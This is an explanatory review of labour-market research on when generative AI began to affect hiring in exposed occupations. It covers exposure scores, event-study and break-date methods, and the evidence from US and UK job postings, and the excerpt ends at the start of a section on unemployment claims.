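# When generative AI began to affect hiring and work: the evidence on timing and on firms' adoption

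## What does it mean to date the effect of generative AI on work?

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code or images on request. Most of the tools that office workers use run on large language models, programs that learn to write in ordinary language from vast amounts of text. The best known, OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, was released to the public at the end of November 2022. Economists have since tried to establish whether such tools have changed how firms hire and, if so, when the change began.

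Studies differ by about two years on when work in AI-exposed jobs began to change. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, date the deterioration to early 2022 and doubt that generative AI is its root cause. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, measure a gap in young people's employment that opens after November 2022. Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, find in a 2026 report that hiring of young people into such jobs did not fall until 2024. Other studies, several of which Frank and colleagues list, find no effect on wages, hours or job openings at any date.

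People disagree about the timing partly because they dispute the evidence, and partly because "when AI began to affect work" can refer to several events that happen months or years apart.

### From a model to a payroll

Before AI can change the number of people in an occupation, roughly this has to happen:

1. A developer trains a capable model.
2. Someone sells, or gives away, a tool that runs on it.
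3. Workers use the tool.
4. A firm builds the tool into its work, connecting it to its own systems and changing who does what.
5. The firm hires fewer people (or more, or different ones), or lets some go.
6. The employment stock, meaning the number of people in jobs at a given moment, moves as a result.

The gaps can be long. According to OpenAI's launch post (2022), ChatGPT's underlying model came from a series that finished training in early 2022, most of a year before the product's release. The step from workers' own use to a rebuilt workflow probably takes longer. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), both economists at Google, write in *Looking for the Ladder* that managers have to decide the model is good enough to replace junior staff, engineers have to put the infrastructure in place, and someone has to redesign the work and secure the data. They find it implausible that firms across the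 economy did all this within six months of ChatGPT's launch.

That seems right for outright replacement. It applies less strongly to leaving a vacancy empty to see whether existing staff can cope with a chatbot's help, since a firm can do that without redesigning a workflow.

A firm may also stop hiring before anyone there uses AI, because it expects AI to do the work later. Economists call this anticipation, and Frank and colleagues give it as one reason why no single release date separates "before AI" from "after AI". But in the experiment they cite as support, employers who saw evidence of what AI can do came to expect more automation without changing their hiring plans accordingly.

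### The tools, in order

A firm could build on a language model well before ChatGPT. On 11 June 2020 OpenAI (2020) opened a programming interface that let other companies' software send text to its GPT-3 models and get text back, though access was by request, in a private test phase. On 21 June 2022, five months before ChatGPT, GitHub (2022) began selling Copilot, which suggests code inside a programmer's editor, to individual developers for $10 a month. As Frank and colleagues point out, clerks, architects and lawyers probably got little from Copilot, so it might explain an early change in programming but hardly one across all office work.

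HISTORY.com's *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025) dates the public release to 30 November 2022. OpenAI offered ChatGPT free as a research preview and warned in the launch post that the chatbot sometimes wrote plausible but wrong answers.

Business versions came in stages. Companies gained access to the ChatGPT model through OpenAI's programming interface on 1 March 2023, and Snap, Instacart and Shopify were among the first to build on it (Kahn, 2023, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for business customers*). OpenAI also changed its terms, setting the price at one tenth of that of its earlier GPT-3.5 models and promising not to train on customers' data unless they opted in (*Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*). It conceded in the same post that its uptime over the previous two months had fallen short.

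Iscenko and Curto Millet mistakenly treat this March 2023 release as the arrival of "the OpenAI API", which firms needed to build custom applications. The API was nearly three years old by then, and the study app Quizlet had worked with GPT-3 for about that long. A firm with engineers could have started earlier than the paper's argument implies, though with older models and at a higher price.

OpenAI released ChatGPT Enterprise on 28 August 2023, with encryption, an administrator's console and a commitment not to train on business data. *Introducing ChatGPT Enterprise* (OpenAI, 2023) reported that teams in over 80% of Fortune 500 companies had adopted ChatGPT. According to a footnote, this figure counts companies whose corporate email domains appear on registered accounts. A company could presumably qualify because a handful of employees had signed up with work addresses, so the figure can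 include firms that had not adopted ChatGPT themselves or reorganised their work around it.

Earlier tools answered questions or completed lines of code. Agents, which carry out jobs of many steps on their own, came later. Anthropic made its coding agent, Claude Code, generally available in May 2025, and in July OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) announced a version of ChatGPT that works through tasks on its own computer. The programmer Simon Willison, in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (2026), calls November 2025 an inflection point for coding. On 9 July 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, an agent for office work that can work on a project for hours. By then more than 5 million people used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, every week, more than a million of them for work outside software, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026).

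An effect that began in 2022 or 2023 therefore has to come from autocomplete and chat, or from anticipation, rather than from agents. Models' underlying ability was already growing before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, when public awareness jumped. Frank and colleagues note that the length of task that models complete in half of attempts has been growing since 2019, at first doubling roughly every seven months and, since 2024, about every three.

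### Which jobs count as exposed

Almost every study in this debate compares occupations that AI could affect a lot with occupations it could affect little. They measure this by exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model could speed up substantially. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes one set of scores from 2023 as a central input to the debate on the future of work.

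Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, produced those scores. They started from O\*NET, a US government database that breaks 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks. Human annotators and the model GPT-4 then sorted tasks into three classes. A task is directly exposed if a person with ChatGPT or a similar tool could do it in half the time or less, at equal quality. It falls into the middle class if the model alone would not achieve that but additional software on top of it could. Otherwise it is not exposed. The most widely used score, beta, gives the middle class half weight:

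$$\beta = \frac{\text{directly exposed tasks} + 0.5 \times \text{tasks that need extra software}}{\text{all tasks}}$$

If a model speeds up four of an occupation's ten tasks directly, four more only with extra software, and two not at all, the occupation's beta is (4 + 0.5 × 4) / 10 = 0.6. Counting only the four direct tasks gives 0.4, which the paper treats as a lower bound, and counting all eight in full gives 0.8, the upper bound.

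O\*NET marks some tasks as core and others as supplemental, and in their actual calculation Eloundou and colleagues count core tasks double. If the four direct tasks in the example were core and the other six supplemental, beta would rise to 0.71. If the four were supplemental and the six core, it would fall to 0.5. Not every paper that uses the scores keeps this weighting (Iscenko and Curto Millet weight all tasks equally), so two papers can use a measure with the same name and rank some occupations differently.

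Beta averages 0.30 across occupations with human labels and 0.34 with GPT-4's labels. Exposure varies widely between occupations, though. Frank and colleagues average exposure scores within broad occupational groups and find 0.07 for construction and 0.74 for computer and mathematical jobs. Researchers typically sort occupations into fifths by exposure and compare the top one or two fifths with the rest over time.

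Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that the score's 50% threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Annotators mostly did not know which occupation an activity belonged to, and they agreed with GPT-4 on about two thirds of labels under the beta scheme, though agreement is much closer for whole occupations. The score does not distinguish tools that help workers from tools that replace them. It also contains no date, and Eloundou and colleagues state that they make no prediction about when anyone will adopt the technology. A study that uses beta therefore takes its turning point entirely from the labour-market series, so anything else that affects the same occupations, at any time, will also show up as a turning point.

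The main alternative is to start from records of AI use. Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, matched over four million conversations with Anthropic's Claude to O\*NET tasks. Software development and writing together made up nearly half of the total. They classed 57% of use as augmentation, where a person learns from the model or refines its output, and 43% as automation, where the person hands over the task with little further involvement.

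Massenkoff and McCrory combine both approaches in a measure called observed exposure. They count a task as covered only if a model could in theory speed it up and Claude's work-related traffic contains enough of it. They give automated use full weight and augmentation half weight, then average over tasks by the time workers spend on each. In computer and mathematical jobs, a model could help with 94% of tasks by the beta measure, but Claude's observed use covers only 33%. In a typical example of the gap, Eloundou and colleagues rate authorising drug refills as fully exposed, but Massenkoff and McCrory have not seen Claude do it.

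Recorded use is closer to what could change hiring, but it covers only one company's customers, who do a lot of coding. The records also start in 2025, so a study that applies them to 2022 assumes that AI first reached the jobs where people now use Claude heavily.

Frank et al. and Brynjolfsson et al. get different dates because they look at different outcomes, not because they use different scores. Both take their main scores from Eloundou et al. and check their results against Claude usage.

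### What each labour-market measure records

One piece of accounting connects most of the outcomes. Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?*, write it for aggregate employment, and it holds for a single occupation as well if moves in and out of the occupation count as hires and separations:

$$E_t = E_{t-1} + H_t - S_t$$

Employment this period equals employment last period, plus hires, minus separations (quits, layoffs and retirements). Suppose an occupation has 1,000 workers, and each month 30 join and 30 leave. If firms cut hiring to 20 a month, hiring falls by a third at once, but employment falls by only 1% in the first month and 6% after six months. If workers also quit less often because there are fewer jobs to move to, as usually happens in a slowdown, employment falls even more slowly.

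Narrow age groups react faster to a hiring slowdown because workers age out of them sooner. Iscenko and Curto Millet imagine an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and a one-year hiring freeze with no layoffs. The group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by 25%, because its oldest members turn 26 and nobody replaces them. Older groups also lose members to age, but workers from the group below replace them. Any hiring freeze would therefore produce a sharp fall among the youngest workers, whatever caused it.

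Job postings should change before all of this, since a firm normally advertises before it hires. The data firm Lightcast scans over 220,000 online sources a day for postings, removes duplicates and assigns each posting to an occupation. But a posting only states an intention to hire. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that generative AI may lead employers to advertise more jobs that they do not seriously intend to fill, which would hide a fall in demand for workers. Massenkoff and McCrory add that fewer postings for one role may be accompanied by more for a related one.

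Payroll records directly measure how many people firms employ. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use records from the payroll company ADP for 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms. These records are reliable on who has a job, but a change in hiring shows up in them only gradually, as it adds up to a change in the number of people employed.

Unemployment claims are harder to place in the sequence. Frank and colleagues use monthly state reports of people still claiming benefits, sorted by their last occupation, and divide by employment in that occupation. This ratio can rise because firms lay people off or because claimants take longer to find work. It misses people who move straight into a worse job and most new graduates, who often have no previous occupation to report and may not qualify for benefits. If firms respond to AI mainly by not hiring beginners, claims could stay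 flat while young people struggle to find work.

Some published indicators cannot date a loss of jobs. One is OECD.AI's relative AI hiring index, which is the growth in hiring for AI skills minus the growth in all hiring. Its median across 27 European countries was negative from 2021 to 2023 and turned sharply positive in 2024. Bertamini and colleagues show that this rise could come from more AI hiring, less hiring of everyone else, or both, and the publisher does not release the underlying counts needed to tell which.

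Effects should normally appear first in job postings, then in hires, then in the number of people employed. Unemployment claims move early if firms lay people off, but late or hardly at all if firms only stop recruiting. A study of postings and a study of headcounts can therefore give dates some months apart and both be right. Iscenko and Curto Millet explain the late-2022 fall in young workers' employment this way, as the delayed result of a hiring slowdown that began that spring. The lag does not explain Massenkoff and McCrory's 2024 date, because that date comes from new job starts, which should follow postings closely.

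## How do economists estimate a start date from labour-market data?

To estimate when AI began to affect an occupation, economists need to know roughly how it would have fared without AI. Nobody can observe that, so most studies use occupations with little exposure to AI for comparison. If employment over two years falls by 6% in exposed occupations and grows by 1% in the others, a difference-in-differences estimate subtracts the second change from the first, giving an effect of −7 percentage points.

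The comparison takes out permanent differences between the groups. It also takes out anything that hits both groups equally, like a recession that cuts all employment by 3%. What remains still mixes two things:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{effect of AI} + \text{difference in how the groups would have changed anyway}$$

Economists assume that the last term is zero, which is called the parallel trends assumption. They can't check it directly for the period after AI arrived. If higher interest rates, for example, had caused exposed occupations to lose 7 points relative to the others, the estimate would be −7 even if AI had no effect.

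To compute this simple version, the researcher also has to choose a date first, to separate the "before" months from the "after" months. An event study postpones that choice by estimating the gap separately for each period.

### The event-study equation

A standard form is

$$\log E_{ot} = \alpha_o + \gamma_t + \sum_{k \neq r} \beta_k \,(X_o \times D^k_t) + \varepsilon_{ot}$$

- $E_{ot}$ is employment in occupation $o$ in period $t$. Postings, hires or unemployment claims could take its place.
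- $\alpha_o$, the occupation effect, is one constant per occupation. It absorbs whatever is always true of that occupation.
- $\gamma_t$, the period effect, is one constant per month or quarter. It absorbs whatever moves all occupations together.
- $X_o$ is the occupation's exposure, often simply 1 for the most exposed fifth and 0 for the rest.
- $D^k_t$ equals 1 in period $k$ and 0 in every other period.
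- $\beta_k$ is the number of interest: how far exposed occupations moved, relative to the others, between a reference period $r$ and period $k$.
- $\varepsilon_{ot}$ is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

When $X_o$ is 0 or 1 and the same occupations appear in every period, each $\beta_k$ is the difference-in-differences between period $r$ and period $k$. Because the outcome is in logs, a $\beta_k$ of −0.07 means employment in exposed occupations is about 7% lower than it would be if it had changed at the same rate as in unexposed ones.

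Some studies use the exposure score instead of the 0 or 1. The coefficient then compares an occupation with no exposed tasks to one where every task is exposed, which can overstate the contrast between real jobs. Construction and computer jobs, the least and most exposed of the broad groups that Frank and colleagues use, differ in exposure by only 0.67, so the estimated gap between them is about two thirds of the coefficient.

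Researchers plot the coefficients over time. If exposed and unexposed occupations were on parallel paths before the supposed cause, the coefficients for that period should be close to zero. If the coefficients were already falling, the study has a pre-trend, and some or all of the later gap may be a continuation of that trend.

If payroll data identify the employer, the researcher can make the comparison stricter by replacing $\gamma_t$ with a separate constant for every firm in every period. These firm-by-time fixed effects remove the influence of anything that affects a whole firm in a given period, such as a lost contract or a company-wide hiring freeze. They can't remove a shock that affects only the firm's software team.

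The first period in which the plotted coefficient differs significantly from zero is an unreliable estimate of the start date, because it depends on the size of the sample as well as on events. If an effect grew by half a point every quarter, a study with a margin of error of 2 points would first detect it in the fifth quarter, while a larger study with a margin of half a point would detect it in the second.

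### The reference period

One period's coefficient has to be set to zero, because the occupation effects already absorb any constant gap between exposed and unexposed jobs. The other coefficients can only measure how the gap differs from its size in that period. Researchers usually choose the period just before the supposed cause.

The choice changes the picture without changing the data. Take an invented case in which exposed employment loses one point against other employment every quarter, with no turning point anywhere:

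| Reference quarter | Q1 2022 | Q2 2022 | Q3 2022 | Q4 2022 | Q1 2023 | Q2 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2022 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 | −5 |
| Q4 2022 | +3 | +2 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

With the later reference, the gap turns negative just after ChatGPT's launch. A reader who looks only at the right-hand side of the second row would see an effect of AI.

Charts that set every series to 1 in November 2022 do the same thing. Dividing each series by its value in that month makes all the lines meet there, and lines with different slopes spread apart to the right. If the researcher had chosen March 2021, the lines would seem to diverge then. Readers can check for this on the left side of the chart, where series that had been moving in parallel overlap. In the invented case, the exposed line instead sits above the other and comes down to meet it.

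Noise in a single reference month also affects every other coefficient. If exposed occupations had an unusually good November 2022, all later months look worse than they were by the same amount. Averaging over a longer base period helps, but only if some recent period can be treated as normal. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found it hard to choose a base year because the pandemic had badly disrupted labour markets.

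### Searching for the date

Economists can also search the data for a start date instead of assuming one. In the simplest version, researchers take a monthly series, pick a candidate month, and calculate one average for the months before it and another for the months after. They then square the difference between each month's value and the average for its period, and add up the squares. A larger total means a worse fit. They repeat this for every candidate month and choose the one with the smallest total. To look for a change in slope, they fit two lines instead of two averages.

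Some month will always come out best, even in a series with no break at all, so the winner needs a stricter test than a date chosen in advance. The econometrician Donald Andrews worked out in 1993 how strict. For a change in one average, a test statistic of about 3.8 is enough at the usual 5% level when the researcher names the date beforehand. When the researcher has searched the middle 70% of the sample for the best date, the statistic has to reach about 8.7. (Months close to either end don't qualify as candidates, because a handful of observations can't pin down an average.)

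Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the search to several breaks. For each possible number of breaks, an algorithm finds the division of the series that fits best. Adding breaks always improves the fit, so the researcher penalises each break and chooses the number with the best penalised score. Frank and colleagues applied this type of procedure to unemployment claims, allowing up to ten breaks and requiring at least twelve months between them.

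If a procedure requires breaks to be at least a year apart and reports breaks exactly a year apart, that requirement may have determined the date. The choice of series also matters. A break in a series that covers only exposed occupations could come from anything that hit the whole economy. A break in the gap between exposed and other occupations is more informative, though it doesn't show what caused the change.

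### Gradual changes and precise dates

A test for a sudden change will find one even if the change was gradual. Suppose a series is flat for three years and then falls by the same amount every month. If a researcher fits a single step to data that include two years of decline, the best-fitting date is 8 months after the decline began. With three years of decline it is 13 months after, and with four years, 18 months after. The date moves later because the best step falls where the series is halfway between its averages before and after the step, and each extra year of decline lowers the later average.

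So two teams could run the same test on the same occupations a year apart and disagree by five months about when the change began.

Allowing several breaks doesn't solve this if the model assumes a constant average between breaks. It then approximates a steady decline with a series of steps, whose dates depend on the penalty for adding breaks and the minimum spacing between them. Searching for a change in slope would recover the onset in this example because the decline is a straight line. But real technologies usually spread slowly at first. If AI's effect did too, its early months would be indistinguishable from noise and the estimated change in slope would still come late.

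### How much does an earlier drift matter?

Many of the series in this debate were already moving before November 2022, and an event study alone does not show how much that matters. Economists traditionally check by testing whether the coefficients before that date differ significantly from zero. A small, noisy study can easily pass this test even when there was an earlier trend, because its margins of error are wide.

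Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth proposed a more useful approach, which is to assume that the trends were not parallel, limit how far apart they could have moved, and report the range of effects consistent with that limit. According to *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a survey of recent methods, these ranges tend to widen when the earlier difference in trends is uncertain, so noisy data no longer give a study an advantage.

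One kind of limit, described in *Beyond Pretrends* (2026), caps the unseen drift after the date at a multiple, $M$, of the largest drift before it. The other limits how quickly the drift may change direction or speed. *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) explains that when this second limit is zero, the earlier drift continues in a straight line.

Suppose the gap between exposed and other occupations widened by 1 point a quarter before the chosen date and by 3 points a quarter in the year after it, or 12 points over that year.

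- If the drift after the date could be as large as before but no larger ($M = 1$), it could account for up to 4 points in either direction. The effect lies between −8 and −16.
- If the drift could be up to three times as large ($M = 3$), the range runs from 0 to −24. A sceptic would have to believe in a drift that big to dismiss the result entirely.
- If the old drift continued in a straight line, it accounts for 4 of the 12 points, and the effect is −8.
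- If the drift could speed up or slow down by half a point each quarter, the effect lies between −3 and −13.

Sampling error would widen all of these ranges further.

This replaces a vague argument about pre-trends with a number that people can dispute, but the number depends heavily on which earlier period they use. If that period includes spring 2020, the largest violation may be very large. Iscenko and Curto Millet show that postings for exposed occupations dropped more than others in that slowdown, when generative AI could not have been responsible. Under the $M = 1$ rule, almost any later gap might then be consistent with no effect. If the earlier period covers only calm years, the same rule probably allows too little for the rapid rise in interest rates in 2022. *Beyond Pretrends* allows researchers to use the average earlier violation instead of the largest, which would reduce the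 influence of a single extraordinary quarter.

A bound also assumes a treatment date. If the earlier drift came from anticipation of AI, it is part of AI's effect, and extending it forward and subtracting it removes some of that effect. Fenaroli (2026), in *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations*, derives bounds that allow for both anticipation and unequal trends. Allowing for some anticipation can even narrow the range, presumably because less of the earlier drift is then attributed to unequal trends.

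Fenaroli also suggests a way to judge how much anticipation is plausible, which works where there is a clear announcement window. Generative AI hardly has one, because firms could have drawn conclusions from GPT-3 in 2020, Copilot in 2022 or ChatGPT itself.

### Is a product release a good treatment date?

Studies that compare averages before and after a date usually use ChatGPT's launch. This date is useful because the launch was sudden, nearly everyone heard of it within months, and workers could use the tool without waiting for their employer to buy anything. A sharp fall that started the next month, and only in exposed jobs, would be hard to explain in other ways.

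The models themselves didn't change suddenly, though. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, finds that the length of task they can complete has grown steadily since 2019. It calls this length, measured by the time a skilled person needs, the "time horizon". In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour. METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put it at up to 27 hours for public models on a new and harder set of mostly software tasks, and found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. This record shows no turning point in November 2022. If capability drives the effect, the damage should have grown gradually and most of it should have come recently.

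Economists could instead use the month in which models' time horizons crossed some useful threshold, such as a full working day. The growth rate is solid enough. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% under every variation tried. The horizons are much less certain. A plausible systematic error in the human completion times would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. That would move the date of any threshold by about four months in either direction if horizons double every 3.6 months, or by about eight months at the older pace of doubling every seven months.

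The threshold would also differ between occupations. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and noted that other tasks may not have sped up as much. A start date that suits programmers may therefore not suit claims adjusters.

Firms also took up the tools at different times, so total hiring can fall gradually even if each firm cuts its hiring abruptly. If a quarter of firms adopt each year and each immediately cuts its hiring by a fifth, total hiring is 5% below its original level in the first year, 10% below in the second, and 20% below by the fourth.

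Economists also look at firms' expectations. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) surveyed managers about how the availability of AI would affect their hiring. "No effect" was the most common answer, but 31.3% expected AI to reduce hiring of entry-level workers and 5.5% expected an increase. Among large firms in the information economy, 43% expected a reduction. These answers are weak evidence that firms have already cut hiring in advance, especially given the earlier experiment in which employers changed their expectations without changing their plans. They do show that many employers have a view about AI's effect on hiring, but managers can form such a view at any time.

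Finally, ChatGPT's launch coincided with a rise in US interest rates. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, and its main rate had been above 3% for only two months when ChatGPT appeared, as Frank and colleagues point out. A variable marking the period after ChatGPT's launch is therefore almost the same as one marking high interest rates, and a regression can barely separate their effects.

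These problems are most serious for studies that reduce their data to one before-and-after comparison. They matter less for an event study that uses late 2022 only as its reference period, because readers can see the coefficients for all the other periods and choose a different starting point.

### Other choices of date

Economists can use the month each firm adopted AI as its start date and line firms up by time since adoption. This accounts for firms adopting at different times, but firms choose when to adopt, and early adopters may already have been growing or shrinking faster than others. The simplest regression also uses early adopters as a comparison group for later ones, so if the effect on early adopters is still growing, the estimate can even have the wrong sign.

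Another option replaces the date with a measured amount of use:

$$\log E_{ot} = \alpha_o + \gamma_t + \theta\, U_{ot} + \varepsilon_{ot}$$

Here $U_{ot}$ is how much workers in occupation $o$ use AI in period $t$, and $\theta$ is the change in log employment associated with one more unit of use. In this model, the effect starts when use starts. The method needs records of use back to 2022, and few exist for whole occupations. Causation could also run the other way, if teams turn to chatbots because their vacancies go unfilled.

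Researchers can also choose not to name a start date, as Fairlie and Wu did when they compared graduates' unemployment in summer 2026 with the four previous summers. This avoids picking a false date, but it doesn't estimate when any effects began.

### From hires to headcount

Even with the right method, a date for employment isn't a date for firms' decisions, because employment is the accumulated result of several years' hiring. The arithmetic is simplest for a group aged 22 to 25 that people join only at 22 and leave only by turning 26. If $N_t$ people join in year $t$, then

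$$E_t = N_t + N_{t-1} + N_{t-2} + N_{t-3}, \qquad E_t - E_{t-1} = N_t - N_{t-4}$$

In the example from Iscenko and Curto Millet, a one-year hiring freeze removes one of the four intakes, so the group shrinks by 25%. The same freeze would shrink a group aged 22 and 23 by half and a group aged 22 to 30 by 11%, so a headline percentage for "young workers" depends partly on the age band the researcher chose.

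The example exaggerates the contrast with older workers, whose numbers stay level there only because nobody quits. In reality, people of all ages leave, so a full hiring freeze would shrink every group, though the youngest group would still shrink fastest.

The table below shows the percentage change in the same group's employment after other changes in hiring, compared with a group whose hiring never changed.

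| Change in the number hired at 22 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hiring in year 1, then normal | −25 | −25 | −25 | −25 | 0 | 0 |
| Permanent 20% cut from year 1 | −5 | −10 | −15 | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| 20% cut in years 1 and 2, then normal | −5 | −10 | −10 | −10 | −5 | 0 |
| Cut of 5%, 10%, 15%, then 20% for good | −1.25 | −3.75 | −7.5 | −12.5 | −16.25 | −18.75 |

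In the second row, firms changed their hiring once, in year 1, and kept to that decision, yet employment falls further behind for four years. This single step would produce yearly coefficients of −5, −10, −15 and −20, which a researcher could easily misread as AI's effect growing as the models improved. A search for a break in this series would also tend to give a date later than the real one, as with any gradual decline.

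The third row could describe a temporary slowdown from high interest rates. It is identical to the permanent cut for the first two years, so economists can't tell the two apart from headcounts alone until the third year, or later if the slowdown lasts longer. In the fourth row, firms adopt one after another. The gap is still widening in year 6, two years after the last firms changed their hiring, and doesn't reach 20% until year 7.

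In the second equation, employment in the group changes by this year's intake minus the intake of four years ago, so a past hiring boom can lower it today. If firms took on 20% more 22-year-olds than usual in 2021 and hired normally in every other year, employment would drop by nearly 5% in 2025 because the large 2021 intake would turn 26 and leave the group.

Headcounts can also hide how firms cut staff. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a firm may freeze hiring, leave posts empty when people quit, or let its newest staff go first, and that these responses look alike in headcounts. To tell them apart, a researcher also needs data on hires and separations. These measures don't all cover the same workers, because someone who starts and leaves within the same quarter counts among all hires and all separations but not in the number employed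 at the quarter's end.

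## When did job postings and unemployment claims in exposed occupations turn?

Job postings usually change before headcounts do, as do unemployment claims when firms lay people off, so both should indicate more precisely than payrolls when demand changed. In the United States, both began to worsen for exposed occupations before ChatGPT came out, though the timing is less certain for claims. British job adverts fell in two steps, one during the pandemic and one after 2022.

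### American job postings

Iscenko and Curto Millet counted more than 238 million US job postings that Lightcast collected between September 2019 and August 2025, about 3.3 million a month. They sorted 767 occupations into fifths by exposure to AI and tracked postings in each fifth. Postings in the most exposed fifth peaked in March and April 2022, seven or eight months before ChatGPT's release, and fell sharply for the rest of the year.

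A peak in one group's postings is weak evidence on its own, because hiring slowed across the economy after 2022. The series also begins half a year before the pandemic, too late to show whether exposed occupations were already falling behind other occupations in the 2010s.

Richard Audoly, Miles Guerin and Giorgio Topa of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York made a stricter comparison in *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), a post on the bank's research blog, Liberty Street Economics. They used Lightcast postings from 2018 to 2025 and Anthropic's exposure scores, which count tasks that people already do with Claude. They called an occupation highly exposed if it scored at least 0.2. Most scores are low, with about 40% of workers in jobs that score zero and fewer than 10% in jobs that score 0.4 or more. They used an event study to estimate the gap in log postings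 between highly exposed occupations and the rest in each quarter, relative to the third quarter of 2022. They gave more weight to occupations that had more postings in 2019.

Exposed occupations had already begun to do worse than less exposed ones before 2022. The economists found no clear further break after ChatGPT's launch, and the gap stopped widening after 2023. Results were similar with other cut-offs for high exposure.

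Postings in exposed occupations began to decline relative to those in other occupations before the peak that Iscenko and Curto Millet found, but both dates can be right. If postings in 2021 had grown by 40% in other occupations and by 30% in exposed ones, exposed occupations would have lost about 7% relative to the rest even though their own postings rose.

Because of the earlier decline, we can't attribute the whole gap after 2022 to AI. AI may still have had some effect, but this comparison lacks the baseline needed to measure it.

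Both teams used Lightcast, so their agreement partly reflects shared data. Frank and colleagues cite some support from another source, the job site Indeed, whose index of software-developer postings also peaked in early 2022 and then fell sharply.

The two teams also split postings by seniority, which Lightcast infers from job titles and descriptions. If firms were using chatbots instead of hiring beginners, junior postings should have fallen further than senior ones. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that junior and senior postings fell roughly in parallel from spring 2022 and that junior postings levelled off sooner. In the event study on Liberty Street Economics, the difference between junior and senior postings in highly exposed occupations fluctuates with no clear trend.

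Data on hires show a somewhat different pattern from postings. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) examines 243 million hires and 407 million postings in four countries. According to *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, a commentary on the paper in the newsletter Forked Lightning, the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Firms could have kept advertising junior jobs but filled more of them with experienced applicants, who are easier to find when vacancies are scarce. If so, the number of junior postings would understate the decline in hiring of beginners.

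### British online adverts

*Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2025, revised August 2026) uses the UK Office for National Statistics' (ONS) counts of online job adverts by occupation and local area from 2017 to mid-2026. To score exposure, the study had nine language models rate 44 kinds of task in each of 25 occupational groups, then weighted the tasks by how important workers said they were. The models disagreed widely about how exposed jobs were. Under 0.1% of British jobs were more than half exposed by one model's ratings, and 38% were by another's. The models agreed much better on how jobs ranked, so the study uses ranks.

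The event study compares adverts within each occupation and area over time. It lets adverts in each region and each broad occupational class follow their own path, so it compares professionals only with other professionals. The reference period is again the third quarter of 2022.

After the launch, job adverts for more exposed occupations fell relative to those for less exposed ones. Between the start of 2023 and mid-2025, new adverts for an occupation at the 75th percentile of exposure fell by about 14% relative to those for one at the 25th percentile. Over the longer period to mid-2026, the relative fall was 12%. The number of adverts live at any one time, a separate series that the ONS stopped publishing in July 2025, fell by about 16% on the same comparison. Both series showed a significant relative decline under all nine sets of ratings.

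The gap had already changed a lot before then. In 2017–19, new adverts for the more exposed of the two occupations, relative to the other, were between 27% and 36% higher than in the third quarter of 2022. That advantage had gone by the third quarter of 2020. Henseke and colleagues conclude that the parallel-trends assumption fails and that their estimates only describe when the series turned.

The British decline came in two stages. The gap was almost exactly the same size in the third quarters of 2020 and 2022, so most of the earlier fall happened around the first pandemic lockdowns. The second fall came after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Taken alone, this pattern fits an effect of AI better than the American one does.

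The second fall disappears after controlling for remote work. Jobs that people can do from home are largely the jobs that score high on exposure (the correlation is 0.82). When Henseke and colleagues let occupations with more remote work follow their own path over time, the average estimate changed from a fall of about 13% to a statistically insignificant rise of about 10%. Seven of the nine models' ratings then gave a significant positive effect and two gave a small negative one, so a researcher using only one model could have reported an effect in either direction. Exposure and remote work vary too closely together in the adverts to separate the effect of AI from that of remote work.

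The underlying ONS figures by occupation are also experimental and likely to change, according to Bank Underground's *Generative AI* (2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog. The post quotes an earlier estimate by Henseke's team that by mid-2025, postings in exposed British occupations were 5.5% lower than they would have been if pre-ChatGPT trends had continued.

### Studies that assume the launch date

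Other economists have used similar data and reported displacement. *Labor Demand in the Age of Generative AI*, a World Bank working paper by Liu, Wang and Yu, treats ChatGPT's release as an outside shock and compares American postings for occupations that AI could easily substitute for with postings for occupations that it could not. Bouke Klein Teeselink analysed millions of British job postings and LinkedIn profiles from 2021 to 2025 and found that the launch marked a turning point, according to King's College London (2025). He and Daniel Carey also studied postings in 39 countries before and after the launch. Postings for occupations with many tasks open to automation fell by 6.1% on average, according to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026).

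Comparisons of this kind can't confirm the date they assume, and their estimates include any earlier trend unless the researcher models it separately. The British study has little basis for modelling such a trend because its data start in 2021, less than two years before the launch and during the pandemic recovery.

### Unemployment claims

Frank and colleagues looked at people who had lost jobs instead of at jobs on offer. From the states' monthly claims reports and annual employment figures, they calculated what they call unemployment risk for each of 22 broad occupation groups, by state and month, from January 2015 to October 2025:

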